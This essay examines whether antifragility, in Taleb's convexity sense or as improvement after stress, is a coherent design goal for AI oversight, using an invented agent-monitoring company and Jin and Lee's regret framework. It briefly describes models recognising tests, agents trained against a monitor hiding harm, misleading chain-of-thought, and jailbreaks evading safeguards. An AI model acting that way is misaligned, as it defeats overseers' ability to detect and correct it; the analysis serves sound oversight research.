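# Is antifragility a coherent design goal for AI oversight systems?

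## What AI oversight is and what a good design goal must do

AI oversight is the work of watching AI systems, judging their behaviour, and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong. An oversight system is the people, software and procedures that do this work. Stressors are events that strain the system, such as attacks, tests, surges of work, faults and incidents. Some researchers now want AI safety measures to be antifragile. The risk scholar Nassim Taleb coined this word in his online essay *Antifragility* (2011) for things that benefit from shocks. An antifragile oversight system would work better after an attack or accident than before it. It is unclear whether engineers can use this idea to decide what to build, even if it sounds desirable.

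*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm both less likely and less severe. An oversight system might achieve only the first, by catching more of the small harms each year but still letting through the most serious one.

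### The parts of an oversight system and what strains them

Companies and governments base decisions about releasing an AI model partly on evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, including whether it could help with a cyberattack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes how these tests lose their value. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, saturates once many models score near the top, and then it hardly separates one model from another. Test awareness, an AI system's recognition that it may be undergoing a test, is a more serious problem because a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Test conditions also differ from real ones to some degree, so a new use can bring a risk that nobody wrote a test for.

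Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people or automated systems attack a system to find its weaknesses. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. One initiative crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use, and teams with little access or money often miss bugs. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn against treating a red team's failure to find problems as proof of low risk. A red team is also a stressor, since it deliberately strains the safeguards when failure would do little harm.

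Automated monitors do much of the oversight once a model is in use. They may check users' inputs, the model's outputs, its internal computations, or its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. When something looks wrong, the software can log it, filter the output, alert a person or shut the system down. Attackers craft inputs to evade these checks, and developers can weaken them by accident. If developers train a model to produce a harmless-looking chain of thought, it can learn to write misleading reasoning that the monitor can no longer rely on as evidence.

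Human reviewers handle cases that call for judgment, in fields such as medicine and policing. In a chat application with millions of users, answers come too fast for people to check every one. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than it deserves. Gaube and colleagues add that reviewers can introduce their own errors and biases. The researchers worry most about making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, because this creates an illusion of control.

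Someone must also be able to intervene in a running system. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists several ways to do this: taking manual control, overwriting an output, halting the operation, or calling in developers who can change the system. If a fault moves fast, a halt may come too late to be of much use. Halting may be impossible once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that allow it to work, because anyone can keep a copy that the developer cannot recall.

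Incident reporting works more slowly. People document cases in which AI has caused harm and share them so that others can take precautions. These reports have to reach whoever could prevent the next incident, but Bengio and colleagues found that data providers, model developers and hosting platforms share little information with one another. California's SB 53 now sets requirements for incident reporting, though in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it too soon to judge the effect of such rules. The volume of incidents also strains reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a steep rise in misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. It also notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, even for safety evaluations, so staff may struggle to understand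 and verify that oversight.

### Fragile, robust and antifragile

Wine glasses sent by post are fragile because rough handling can only harm them. An iron doorstop in the same parcel is robust because it arrives unchanged. Taleb argues that the real opposite of fragile is antifragile, which describes things that tend to benefit from rough handling, although most people would say the opposite is robust. Muscle is an everyday example of antifragility, since it wastes away without load and grows when it has work to do.

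Taleb's middle category, robustness, is broad. His example from Greek myth is the phoenix, which burns and then rises from its ashes. Engineers would usually call that resilience, which means continuing to work through a disturbance or recovering from it. They use "robustness" for holding performance steady under a known range of stressors. The difference matters for oversight because building a monitor that never goes down and building one that restarts within a minute are separate achievements with different costs.

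Nothing is antifragile without limit. Taleb says that organisms benefit from stressors "up to a point", and a weight that is too heavy tears a muscle instead of building it. He also notes that a thing can be fragile to some events and not to others. A claim that a system is antifragile therefore needs to specify the stressor and the range over which the claim holds. Taleb's formal definition concerns variability. It says that an antifragile thing does better on average when stress is uneven, which is different from growing stronger after each blow.

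Writers on AI have applied antifragility to quite different things. In *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, the Ericsson researchers Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath (2018) proposed an architecture for machines that plan their own actions, and reported that a wheeled robot developed antifragile behaviour towards an oil spill. *Safe Design Principles*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book, lists antifragility beside redundancy and fail-safes, and illustrates it with an organization that investigates a major industrial accident and then changes its structure and processes to make a repeat less likely. The robot improves by itself, whereas in the textbook example the organization improves and the plant's machinery might stay the same. *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025) urges the whole field of AI safety to adopt an antifragile perspective.

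### An invented monitor and three levels of system

An invented example shows the difference. A company runs AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on other software. A monitor watches 10,000 agent sessions a week, and in 100 of them the agent does something harmful. The monitor catches 90 of these, so its miss rate, the share of harmful actions it fails to catch, is 10%. The team in charge of the monitor updates it after each confirmed miss.

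The word "confirmed" matters because a real team would not know the total number of harmful sessions, which this invented example sets at 100. It would see the 90 that the monitor caught, and it would learn of a miss only when a customer complained, an auditor reviewed old sessions or the damage became apparent. If four of the ten misses were discovered, the team could not learn from the other six, and it would estimate its miss rate at about 4% (4 of 94 known harmful sessions), less than half the true figure.

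A second check might catch what the monitor misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this defence-in-depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that one still works when another fails. Suppose the company adds a check that also misses 10% of harmful sessions. About one harmful session a week gets past both if the check's failures are independent of the monitor's, but all ten do if it misses the same sessions as the monitor.

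The example contains three levels. The overseen AI, here the agents, is at the bottom, and the monitor is above it. The institution surrounds both and includes the update team, the reviewers, the managers, the rules they follow and any outside body that can make them act. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between a task layer and an oversight layer, each with its own people, technology and organization. In their hospital example, the task layer includes an AI tool that looks for bleeding on head scans and the doctors who use it. The oversight layer includes the software that flags possible misdiagnoses and the senior radiologist who audits decisions.

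They also split oversight by what it acts on. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. Systemic oversight covers many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital officer uses patients' reports to order the developers to retrain a model. In the invented company, the monitor does real-time oversight and the team that updates it does systemic oversight.

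A claim of improvement can be true at one level and false at another. Suppose the company trains its agents against the monitor's scores. Harmful sessions fall from 100 a week to 50, so anyone who studied only the agents would report a success. But the agents hide the remaining harm better, and the monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. As a result, 20 harmful sessions a week get past the monitor, up from 10.

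An institution can also learn from a shock while its monitoring software and the model its agents run on stay the same. For example, after a bad week, managers take away the agents' permission to make payments. Harmful sessions fall to 40, and the monitor still misses 10% of them, so four get through. Calling the whole arrangement antifragile would hide that the improvement came from removing the permission, and that a manager could undo it by restoring the permission.

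### Five tests of a coherent design goal

People set goals to get closer to what they want. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, names four properties that help a goal serve this purpose: it is precise, people can evaluate their progress towards it, they can reach or at least approach it, and it motivates them. People who propose a goal with a new name must also show that the new word adds something. A coherent design goal therefore has to pass five tests: people can define it, it differs from the goals they already have, they can check their progress towards it, they can achieve it, and it is worth wanting.

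A design goal must first be clearly defined, because the other tests depend on it. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, asks that every requirement have only one possible interpretation for all its intended audiences. "Make the monitor antifragile" does not meet that standard as written. One engineer might take it to mean that the miss rate should fall after each attack. Another might aim for a monitor that misses less when attacks come in bursts than when they arrive evenly. They would build different monitors, and both could fairly claim to have followed the instruction.

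To pass the test of difference, a new goal must add something to existing ones. In *What Makes a Concept Good?*, Gerring (1999) lists differentiation as one of eight criteria for concepts in social science, and complains about words with similar meanings that take over one another's attributes. Antifragility is close in meaning to robustness and resilience. If it means only that a team repairs faults after finding them, software engineers have had the same goal for decades and call it maintenance.

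People can check a goal if some observation could show that they have missed it. Having a number is not enough. Edvardsson Björnberg gives the example of a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes and adopts the sub-goal of solving a larger percentage of sex crimes. It then removes from its list any sex crime still unsolved after three weeks, which raises the percentage without solving any more crimes. The monitor's team could improve its figure in the same way by confirming fewer misses.

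A design goal should be achievable, but not something that would happen anyway. No oversight system could improve after every conceivable shock, because some shocks would destroy it, but one might improve after shocks of a stated kind and size. Edvardsson Björnberg regards a goal as rather meaningless if people would have reached it without adopting it. A falling miss rate would be such a goal if the company were already about to buy a better monitor. Hidden assumptions can also make a goal look easier to reach than it is, and NASA's requirements checklist includes writing assumptions down and confirming them early. The main assumption here is that the team hears about the misses it means to learn from.

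Last, the goal has to be worth pursuing, which is a stricter test than whether it motivates people, since people can pursue a bad goal with great energy. An oversight goal should make harm less likely and less severe, the standard in Gaube and colleagues' definition, and what is lost in getting there counts too. Antifragility conflicts awkwardly with this standard, because an oversight system exists to keep harmful events rare, while a system that gains from shocks seems to need a supply of them. If the invented monitor improves only after confirmed misses, its team can learn more from a week with ten misses than from a week with one, but the extra misses harm customers. Red-team attacks could provide the lessons with less harm, provided that what the team learns from them also works against real attacks.

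## Taleb's definition of antifragility as gain from variability

In a 2011 essay, Taleb formally defines a system as antifragile if it does better on average when the same total stress comes in unequal doses rather than equal ones. A system can meet this definition even if it never changes between doses.

Taleb explains fragility with the example of a grandmother who spends two hours in a room. She is comfortable if the temperature stays at 70°F. An hour at 0°F followed by an hour at 140°F has the same average but would seriously harm her. Her health is therefore fragile to variations in temperature, and anyone who knew only the average would miss the danger.

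The mathematics behind this is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. If a curve is convex, or bends upward, the average of its values at several points is at least as high as its value at the average point. If the curve is concave, or bends downward, the average is at most as high. Taleb illustrates this with a die that pays the square of the number rolled. The average roll is 3.5, and 3.5 squared is 12.25, but the average of the six possible payments is about 15.17. The extra 2.92 comes from the spread of the rolls.

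### From a coffee cup to a theorem

In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of his book *Antifragile*, Taleb (2012) retells a rabbinical story about a king who swore to crush his son with a large stone. An adviser told the king to break the stone into pebbles and throw those instead. The pebbles weigh as much as the stone but do far less harm. Similarly, crashing a car into a wall once at 50 miles per hour does more damage than crashing it ten times at 5.

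Taleb uses a coffee cup to argue that harm to anything fragile must grow faster than the force of the shock. A cup in daily use receives many small knocks. If harm were proportional to force, those knocks would soon add up to the equivalent of one blow hard enough to break it. The cup is still whole, so a small knock must do disproportionately less harm than a large one. He makes the same point about earthquakes. About 8,000 tiny ones occur each day, or three million a year, and buildings could not survive them if each did its proportional share of a large earthquake's damage.

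The argument assumes that damage accumulates in the object itself, which is reasonable for a cup but not for an oversight system. In the invented company, customers bear the harm when the monitor misses something, and the monitor keeps running. It could miss one harmful session a day for years, in strict proportion to its workload, without ever breaking. Its owners therefore can't infer the shape of its response from the fact that it is still in service, and would have to measure it.

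Antifragile things have the opposite curve. For a weightlifter who is not yet near their limit, lifting 100 pounds once builds more strength than lifting 50 pounds twice, because the second 50 pounds on the bar add more benefit than the first.

Many readers remember the book's stories better than its argument about convexity, which has annoyed Taleb. In *Letter to the Editor of the Guardian Book Review Section*, written after a critical review, he called convexity the book's central idea and counted 607 references to it and related concepts. His simple practical test was that a company is fragile if a 10% fall in sales would cut its profits by more than a 10% rise would increase them. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Nassim Nicholas Taleb to prevail in an uncertain world get convex* (2013), experts found the test trivial, so Taleb worked with mathematicians to restate it in difficult theorems.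 He says the experts then took him seriously.

In *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, a letter to *Nature*, Taleb insisted that the link between fragility, convexity and sensitivity to disorder is mathematical and does not come from empirical data. He is right about the link, because if a response is convex over some range, unevenness within that range helps on average. But only observation can establish whether a particular monitor has a convex response.

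### The threshold K and the left tail

The theorems are in Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, which appeared in the journal Quantitative Finance in 2013. Their definition of fragility concerns the left tail, meaning the rare, very bad outcomes at the far end of a distribution. It has three ingredients:

- A threshold, K, marks the level below which an outcome counts as seriously bad. For a cup, this could be the point at which it breaks.
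- The left semi-deviation, s⁻, measures how widely outcomes spread on the bad side of the centre. It is the average distance below the centre, with every outcome above the centre counting as zero.
- The tail shortfall, ξ, is the part of s⁻ that comes from outcomes worse than K.

Fragility is the rate at which harm beyond the threshold (ξ) grows as the spread of ordinary bad outcomes (s⁻) grows, or ∂ξ/∂s⁻. A thing is very fragile if a small increase in that spread causes a large increase in that harm.

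Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose spread turns out to be 10% wider than expected. The tail shortfall rises by about 20% if K is one standard deviation below the centre, and by about 140% if K is three standard deviations below. So a small error about ordinary variation becomes a large error about rare events, the events oversight most needs to prevent.

Taleb and Douady point out that one exposure can be more fragile than another at one threshold K and much less fragile at a lower one. The invented company might set K at 30 missed sessions in a week, or at a week bad enough to permanently lose its customers' data. One monitor might be better at avoiding the 30 misses and another at avoiding the data loss, so a claim that a monitor is "less fragile" is incomplete without a threshold.

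People can rarely observe the whole distribution of outcomes, especially its tail. Taleb and Douady therefore look at how an object responds to an outside stressor, such as how a house responds to earthquakes, and call the result inherited fragility. They prove that a concave response on the loss side makes the outcome more fragile than the stressor, provided K is far enough from the centre. In their example with a normal distribution, K has to be at least about 1.6 standard deviations below the centre. An engineer can therefore look for fragility in the shape of the response curve without knowing the exact probability of a disaster.

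Antifragility is more than the reverse of fragility. Taleb and Douady require a response to gain from spread on the good side and to have limited fragility on the bad side, and they note that describing this takes at least two numbers. Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, a paper about cancer treatment, keep both conditions and explain the second with the maxim "to do well one must first survive". A gambler with a small chance of a fortune and a small chance of bankruptcy is not antifragile, because the large upside does not limit the risk of ruin.

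Taleb and Douady sort all payoffs into four classes. A tail is "fat" if extreme outcomes carry a lot of weight and "thin" if they carry little.

| Class | Bad outcomes (left tail) | Good outcomes (right tail) | Shape of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, type 1 | Fat | Fat | Concave for losses, convex for gains |
| Fragile, type 2 | Fat | Thin | Concave |
| Robust | Thin | Thin | Convex for losses, concave for gains |
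| Antifragile | Thin | Fat, and thicker than the left | Convex |

### The convexity test and its changing signs

The theory leads to a test that needs only three measurements. Let f(x) be the benefit a system delivers when a stressor has size x, and let d be a step up or down from that size. The test is:

[f(x+d) + f(x−d)]/2 − f(x)

The result is the average benefit from one large and one small dose, minus the benefit from a dose midway between them. A positive result means that unevenness helps and the response is convex over that range. A negative result means that unevenness hurts, and zero means that only the average dose matters.

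Taleb and Douady give an example from public finance. A government expects unemployment of 9% and therefore a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion, although expected unemployment is still 9%. If we count the deficit as a negative benefit, the test gives −112.5 billion. The government's forecast is too low by 112.5 billion because it treats unemployment as fixed at 9%.

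*A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Schmieder, Kinda and colleagues, 2012), an International Monetary Fund paper that Taleb co-wrote, applied the idea to bank stress tests. An ordinary stress test estimates how much a bank would lose if, say, the stock market fell by 15%. Taleb and Douady would also ask for the results at 10% and 20%. If the bank's losses grow more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, they are accelerating, and the bank is in more danger than the 15% result alone suggests. Taleb and Douady cite the bank Dexia, which got into serious trouble days after passing a stress test.

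*(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (Taleb, 2018) later applied the test to medicine, describing antifragility as a local convex response. Taleb and West used this definition to compare schedules of cancer drugs. A doctor could give a patient the same dose twice, or 120% of it followed by 80%. If the response is convex over the range of doses, the uneven schedule works better, and 140% followed by 60% works better still. Taleb and West state that antifragility applies only to a specific range of variation and a single random variable. The higher and lower doses, x+d and x−d, must therefore both lie inside the claimed range, and a result for one drug implies nothing about another.

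Whether a positive value of Taleb and West's formula is good or bad depends on what f measures. They call the quantity "local fragility", although a positive value means a gain when f is a benefit. When f measures tumour growth, a negative value is good, because uneven doses then leave fewer cancer cells. They also say that a convex dose-response curve increases fragility, which is true if f measures harm. Their approximation for small steps has a minus sign that contradicts their definition. For small d, the test as written above is roughly (d²/2) × f″(x), where f″ is the curvature, so doubling the unevenness roughly quadruples the effect. It is safest to always define f as a benefit and write harm as a negative number.

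### The test on the invented monitor

The invented monitor misses 10 harmful sessions in a normal week of 10,000. Suppose it misses 2 in a quiet week of 5,000 sessions and 40 in a busy week of 15,000. If 1% of sessions are harmful throughout, the miss rate is 4% in a quiet week, 10% in a normal one and about 27% in a busy one. The miss rate could rise with volume because the monitor passes doubtful cases to human reviewers, who have time to read them carefully in quiet weeks but only to skim them in busy ones.

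The benefit is the negative of the number of misses, so the three values are −2, −10 and −40. Alternating quiet and busy weeks give an average of −21, against −10 for steady weeks, so the test result is the difference, −11. The company handles the same number of sessions in both cases, but an average of 11 more harmful sessions a week get through when the load is uneven. A manager who planned for the average load would expect fewer than half the misses that occur.

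With a steady miss rate of 10%, the monitor would instead miss 5, 10 and 15 sessions at the three loads, and the test result would be zero. Busy weeks would still bring more harm than quiet ones, but the unevenness of the load would add none. The test therefore separates harm caused by the amount of work from harm caused by work arriving in bursts. In the first case, the company needs a better monitor. In the second, it could also bring in extra reviewers for busy weeks or hold less urgent sessions until a quiet one.

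The same company's adversarial tests could have a convex response. Suppose intensity is the number of attackers who work together, and tests with 5, 10 and 15 attackers find 1, 4 and 12 weaknesses. Larger teams might do disproportionately well because their members can combine partial attacks that would fail separately. One small and one large test find an average of 6.5 weaknesses, compared with 4 for two medium tests, so the result is +2.5. If the attackers work on an isolated copy of the monitor, the worst outcome is a wasted day, so the left tail is also short.

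Over this range, the testing programme gains from variability even if nobody repairs the weaknesses it finds. In that case, the next tests will find the same weaknesses and the monitor will miss as many harmful sessions as before. Taleb's formal definition covers this case because it concerns the shape of a response at a given time. People also call a company "antifragile" if it gets better at handling later attacks, but that is a separate property.

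A monitor can pass the convexity test because it is very bad. Suppose weak, medium and strong attacks get past a monitor 10%, 95% and 100% of the time. An equal mix of weak and strong attacks has an average miss rate of 55%, against 95% for medium attacks, so the test gives a gain of 40 percentage points. Varying attack strength helps here only because medium attacks already get through almost every time, so strong ones can barely raise the miss rate. Taleb and West likewise note that harm levels off once something has completely broken. The requirement of a short left tail rules out such cases, but an engineer who used only the three-point test would miss the problem.

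### Zero harm as an upper limit

The best result a safety control can achieve is that no harm occurs. The invented monitor can never do better than zero misses in a week, but it can do much worse, and a single missed session might be the one in which an agent deletes a hospital's records. Its outcomes have a thin right tail and possibly a fat left one. In Taleb and Douady's classification, the monitor is therefore fragile (type 2) unless something limits the losses, in which case it is robust. It cannot be antifragile, because that class requires a right tail thicker than the left.

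Oversight resembles selling insurance much more than it resembles venture capital. An insurer receives a fixed premium in good years and owes a large sum in bad ones. In his 2011 essay, Taleb classified this kind of position, which traders call short optionality, as fragile, and venture capital, with its small losses and occasional enormous gains, as antifragile. Designers of oversight can cap the largest losses by limiting what the overseen AI can do, as when managers take away the agents' permission to make payments. The result would be robustness, which Taleb and Douady illustrate with a bet whose loss cannot exceed the stake.

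A defender of antifragile oversight could instead measure benefit as harm averted, which has no obvious upper limit, since a monitor that stops a worse attack averts more harm. But the company scores higher on this measure when it is attacked, even though a week in which the monitor stops ten dangerous sessions is no better for customers than a week with none. Information is a more promising measure, because one unusually revealing test could lead to repairs that prevent harm for years. Even so, those repairs ultimately benefit customers by reducing harm, which cannot fall below zero.

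An upper limit also rules out endless convex gains. On a rising convex curve, each equal step adds at least as much as the one before. Suppose one step up in attack strength raised a monitor's catch rate from 90% to 92%. If the curve stayed convex, every further step would add at least two percentage points, and the fifth further step would take the catch rate above 100%. The curve therefore has to flatten or turn down before then. Taleb and West make the same point about medicine, where every smooth response with a ceiling becomes concave as it approaches the ceiling, so steady doses work better than variable ones near the ceiling.

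The testing programme also has a ceiling, because the monitor has a finite number of weaknesses. If it has 14, a test with 20 attackers can find no more than that. Tests with 10 and 20 attackers would then find at most 9 on average, while two tests with 15 attackers would find 12 each. For the same company and monitor, changing the range moves the result from +2.5 at an intensity of 10 to −3 or worse at an intensity of 15.

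Because of this ceiling, oversight can improve under stress and still lose from variability. Suppose that one, two or three red-team exercises a year leave the monitor with 10, 6 or 4 misses a week. Each added exercise helps, but by less as misses approach zero. Alternating between one and three exercises a year would leave an average of 7 misses a week, against 6 with a steady two. The programme therefore fails Taleb's formal test for antifragility, though most people would call it a success. The company should run as many exercises as it can afford and spread them evenly across years.

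### One kind of disorder or all of them

Taleb and Douady apply their measure to what they call the "disorder cluster", a list of fifteen items that includes uncertainty, chance, volatility, time, error, stressors and the unknown. Taleb and West go further, stating in a footnote that a positive sensitivity to one item means a positive sensitivity to all the others. If this were true, a company could show that its oversight system gains from one kind of disorder that is safe and inexpensive to produce, such as variation in the intensity of its tests, and conclude that the system also gains from attacks nobody has thought of.

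The claim is partly sound, because real fluctuations in a variable and ignorance about it can have the same effect on an average. If the invented company knows that next week will bring either 5,000 or 15,000 sessions with equal probability, it should expect 21 misses, the same average it gets when loads really alternate. The deficit example works the same way. A system that loses from variation in its load therefore also loses from uncertainty about its load, as long as both produce the same spread of possible values.

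The claim is weaker when extended from the spread of a stressor to its size. Taleb and Douady justify the extension by noting that s⁻ rises both when a distribution widens and when it shifts towards worse outcomes. But in a normal distribution with K three standard deviations below the centre, widening adds almost four times as much to the tail shortfall as a shift that raises s⁻ by the same amount. When the response is curved, the two changes can even have opposite effects. The red-team programme above, for example, gains from more exercises but loses from uneven ones.

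Taleb lists hormesis, in which a small dose of something harmful does an organism good, as an example of antifragility. Falkenblog (2019), a finance blog critical of Taleb, objects that gaining from a dose is like owning a share that tends to rise with the market, whereas Taleb's formal definition concerns gaining from the size of the market's swings. The criticism is fair to the extent that a benefit from one small dose does not show that uneven doses are better than even ones. Taleb and West could answer that a response with a floor is convex at very low doses, but they would have to show that the doses in question lie in that range.

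The claim fails when the kinds of disorder act through different variables. An option is the standard example of something that gains from volatility. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Antifragile* describes one that costs $1 and gives its owner the right to buy oil next year at today's price of $10. If oil rises to $20, the owner makes $9 after the cost of the option, and if it falls to $1, the owner loses only the $1 paid, so large price swings help. But Falkenblog's *Taleb mishandles fragility* (2012) points out that options lose value as time passes, and that people have generally paid too much for them. Time is on the list of fifteen items, so even Taleb's model case gains from one item, volatility, and loses from another, time.

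The invented company has the same problem. Its testing programme gains from uneven test intensity, while its monitor, part of the same oversight system, loses from uneven loads. Neither result predicts the other. Taleb and West's rule that antifragility concerns a single random variable fits this case much better than their footnote does. An engineer who accepts the rule has to repeat the antifragility test for each stressor that matters, and cannot run it on a stressor nobody has identified.

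### Kovalenko and Sornette's objection

In *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, Kovalenko and Sornette (2012) deny that antifragility exists. They accept that people can design strategies that benefit from variability on average, "but not any variability". Such strategies benefit from particular stressors but remain vulnerable to others, including shocks larger than their designers planned for. Kovalenko and Sornette consider it dangerous to call these strategies antifragile because the term hides this vulnerability.

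Kovalenko and Sornette's main evidence comes from put options, which give the owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price and so become valuable when its price collapses. Someone else has to sell the option and be able to pay. In the 1980s many large American investors imitated put options with a strategy called portfolio insurance, which sold shares automatically as prices fell. By their account, more than a third of US institutional investors had adopted it by October 1987. When the market began to drop, these investors' sales pushed prices down further, which triggered more sales. The strategy could protect a few investors from a fall, but it helped to cause a crash when so many used it at once.

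By 2008 the insurer AIG had sold vast numbers of contracts that paid out if mortgage investments failed. The buyers had what looked like an ideal antifragile position because they would profit from a disaster in the housing market. When the market collapsed, AIG could not pay them until the US government rescued it. The buyers gained from moderate trouble, but in severe trouble their gains depended on a rescue that the contracts did not promise.

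From 2011 onwards, Taleb limited his claims to a certain range of variations, which offers an answer to the charge about excessive variability. Taleb and Douady also describe an insured house as robust only on the assumption that the insurance company is not a source of variation. On this reading, the 1987 and 2008 failures happened outside the range or violated an assumption, so they do not refute a claim about what happens inside it. Kovalenko and Sornette therefore go too far when they conclude that antifragility does not exist, because their cases show only that it is not a general property of a system.

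However, a claim that holds only within a range is useful only if people know where the range ends, and the buyers of AIG's contracts did not. Taleb and Douady suggest repeating the test with larger and larger steps to see whether the result changes. This works for a curve that someone can calculate or safely measure, but it would not have helped buyers who left the possibility of AIG failing out of their calculations.

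Kovalenko and Sornette also ask what people give up to become antifragile. They observe that many of Taleb's antifragile examples, such as artisans and hunter-gatherers, produce far less than the fragile systems he contrasts them with. They argue that, taken to the extreme, Taleb's reasoning would make a beggar's position enviable, because he has nothing to lose and something to gain from almost any change, as long as he survives. An oversight system could reach a similar state by blocking every session, which would ensure that it missed nothing at any load but leave the company without a product.

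The dependence on others is the more practical warning for oversight. Suppose the invented company pays an outside firm to supply extra reviewers on demand in busy weeks. Its misses stay low in every busy week for a year, and a convexity test on that year's records shows no penalty for uneven loads. But the firm has sold the same service to twenty other AI companies. When a new attack hits all of them in the same week, the firm can send reviewers to only a few, and the company is left to handle 15,000 sessions with enough staff for 10,000.

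## Improving after stress, a second meaning of antifragility

Taleb's formal definition covers systems that never change, but most engineers and AI researchers who call a system antifragile mean that it learns from one stressor to handle later ones better. A monitor with this gain from experience would handle attacks better next month because of the attacks it faced this month. Mujumdar and colleagues reviewed earlier work on communication networks, aerospace, health care and cloud computing, and found that this work described antifragile systems as learning from failure, sometimes after a delay.

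Some engineers do keep Taleb's sense. In *Antifragility in complex dynamical systems*, Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues (2024) review uses of the idea in traffic control, robotics, cancer therapy and antibiotics, and define it as a benefit from variability in the environment. In technical systems, they call the benefit intrinsic if it comes from the shape of the system's own response curve, inherited if it comes from signals in the environment, and induced if it comes from a feedback controller. *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024), a paper on traffic, also uses Jensen's inequality and treats the ability to adapt as only "proto-antifragility". A traffic engineer and a software engineer could therefore both promise an antifragile controller and deliver different things. The traffic engineer's controller would do better in uneven traffic than in steady traffic from the day it was switched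 on, while the software engineer's would improve after each traffic jam.

### The case against one-off robustness tests

Jin and Lee make the fullest argument in AI safety for gain from experience. They object to the common practice of testing a model's robustness once, before release, against a fixed set of tests, for three reasons. First, the environment changes. New jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, often appear within days of an update to the safeguards. Second, testers have an incomplete picture of the world, so they leave out events they consider impossible. Third, a system that meets no new challenges may lose its ability to cope with them.

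The first two reasons are strong, and they apply even to a careful and honest test. A pass shows that the model withstood the attacks testers knew about at the time. Developers who treat it as lasting proof of safety can end up less safe than before, because they stop looking for weaknesses.

The third reason is weaker because it relies on a comparison with living things. Unlike an unused muscle, a software monitor that nobody retrains keeps the abilities it had. Its results may still get worse because attacks change, which repeats the first reason, or because developers retrain it on a narrow task. The comparison fits human reviewers better, since they may forget how to handle a serious case if they don't see one for a year.

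Jin and Lee want to supplement robustness tests, which they regard as a safety net that makes experiments possible. They recommend four measures that a company could adopt without using the word "antifragile": repeated stress tests on isolated copies, benchmarks that incorporate new attacks, feedback after release, and a public catalogue of AI vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software.

### The perceived and the real environment

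The formal part of the argument uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It has a set of situations, the actions available, the probability of each result and a reward for each step. Jin and Lee use one such model for the real environment, M, and another for the environment as the developers believe it to be, M†. M† can distort reality if the developers believe that a rare event is impossible or that a terrible loss is mild.

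Developers choose the policy, or rule for acting, that looks best in the perceived environment. The robustness gap is the amount by which this policy falls short of the best possible one in the real environment:

Δ(t) = V_M(π*) − V_M(π†_t)

Here V_M is the value a policy achieves in the real environment, π* is the best policy there, and π†_t is the policy that looks best to the developers at time t.

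Suppose the company from the earlier examples can spread its reviewers across all agent sessions or move most of them from payments to code. It believes that agents almost never commit payment fraud, so it expects weekly losses of $55,000 if it spreads the reviewers and $50,000 if it moves them, and it decides to move them. But agents actually commit fraud quite often, and the true weekly losses are $60,000 for spreading and $90,000 for moving, so the robustness gap is $30,000 a week.

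Jin and Lee prove that the gap is at least the error on the chosen plan, minus the error on the better plan, minus how much better the chosen plan looked. The company misjudged its chosen plan by $40,000 and the better plan by $5,000, and it thought its choice was $5,000 better, which gives exactly $30,000. A large gap therefore arises when a plan looks slightly better than its rivals but has been misjudged by much more.

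They also conclude that such gaps are inevitable in complex systems, but their theorem shows only that in any environment with at least three situations and two steps, someone could construct a mistaken picture that leads to catastrophe. A particular team might not hold such a picture. The history of attacks on machine learning better supports the practical conclusion, since researchers considered one kind of attack after another unlikely or impractical until somebody demonstrated it.

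### The fast loop and the slow loop

Improvement happens in two loops. In the fast loop, developers look for a better policy within their current picture of the world. In the slow loop, the wider community revises that picture after it discovers new attacks or situations.

The invented company runs its fast loop every day when it adjusts the monitor's alert thresholds. Even if it finds the best possible thresholds for code, this will never send the reviewers back to payments, because the company's picture contains almost no payment fraud. The slow loop is where someone has to discover the fraud and change the picture. This distinction is the most useful part of Jin and Lee's argument because it explains how a team can improve steadily on its own measures while the largest danger remains unchanged.

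They measure progress by regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy in a chosen comparison environment. At each step t of the slow loop, they average the shortfall over all the attempts in the fast loop. They then average the results over the T steps so far:

R(T) = (1/T) × [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)]

A system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if R(T) rises. Jin and Lee expect few systems to keep R(T) level for long, because threats accumulate against any system that doesn't change.

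### What a falling average can hide

A running average can fall while the system gets worse. Suppose the gaps at three successive steps are 10, 2 and 4. The running averages are 10, 6 and about 5.3, so the system counts as antifragile throughout, even though its gap doubled at the last step.

The average falls whenever the newest gap is smaller than the average so far, so a company that releases a very bad first version could earn the label for years, even if later gaps keep growing. For example, if the first gap is 100 and the following ones are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 13, the average falls at every step, even though the gap grows twelve times in a row.

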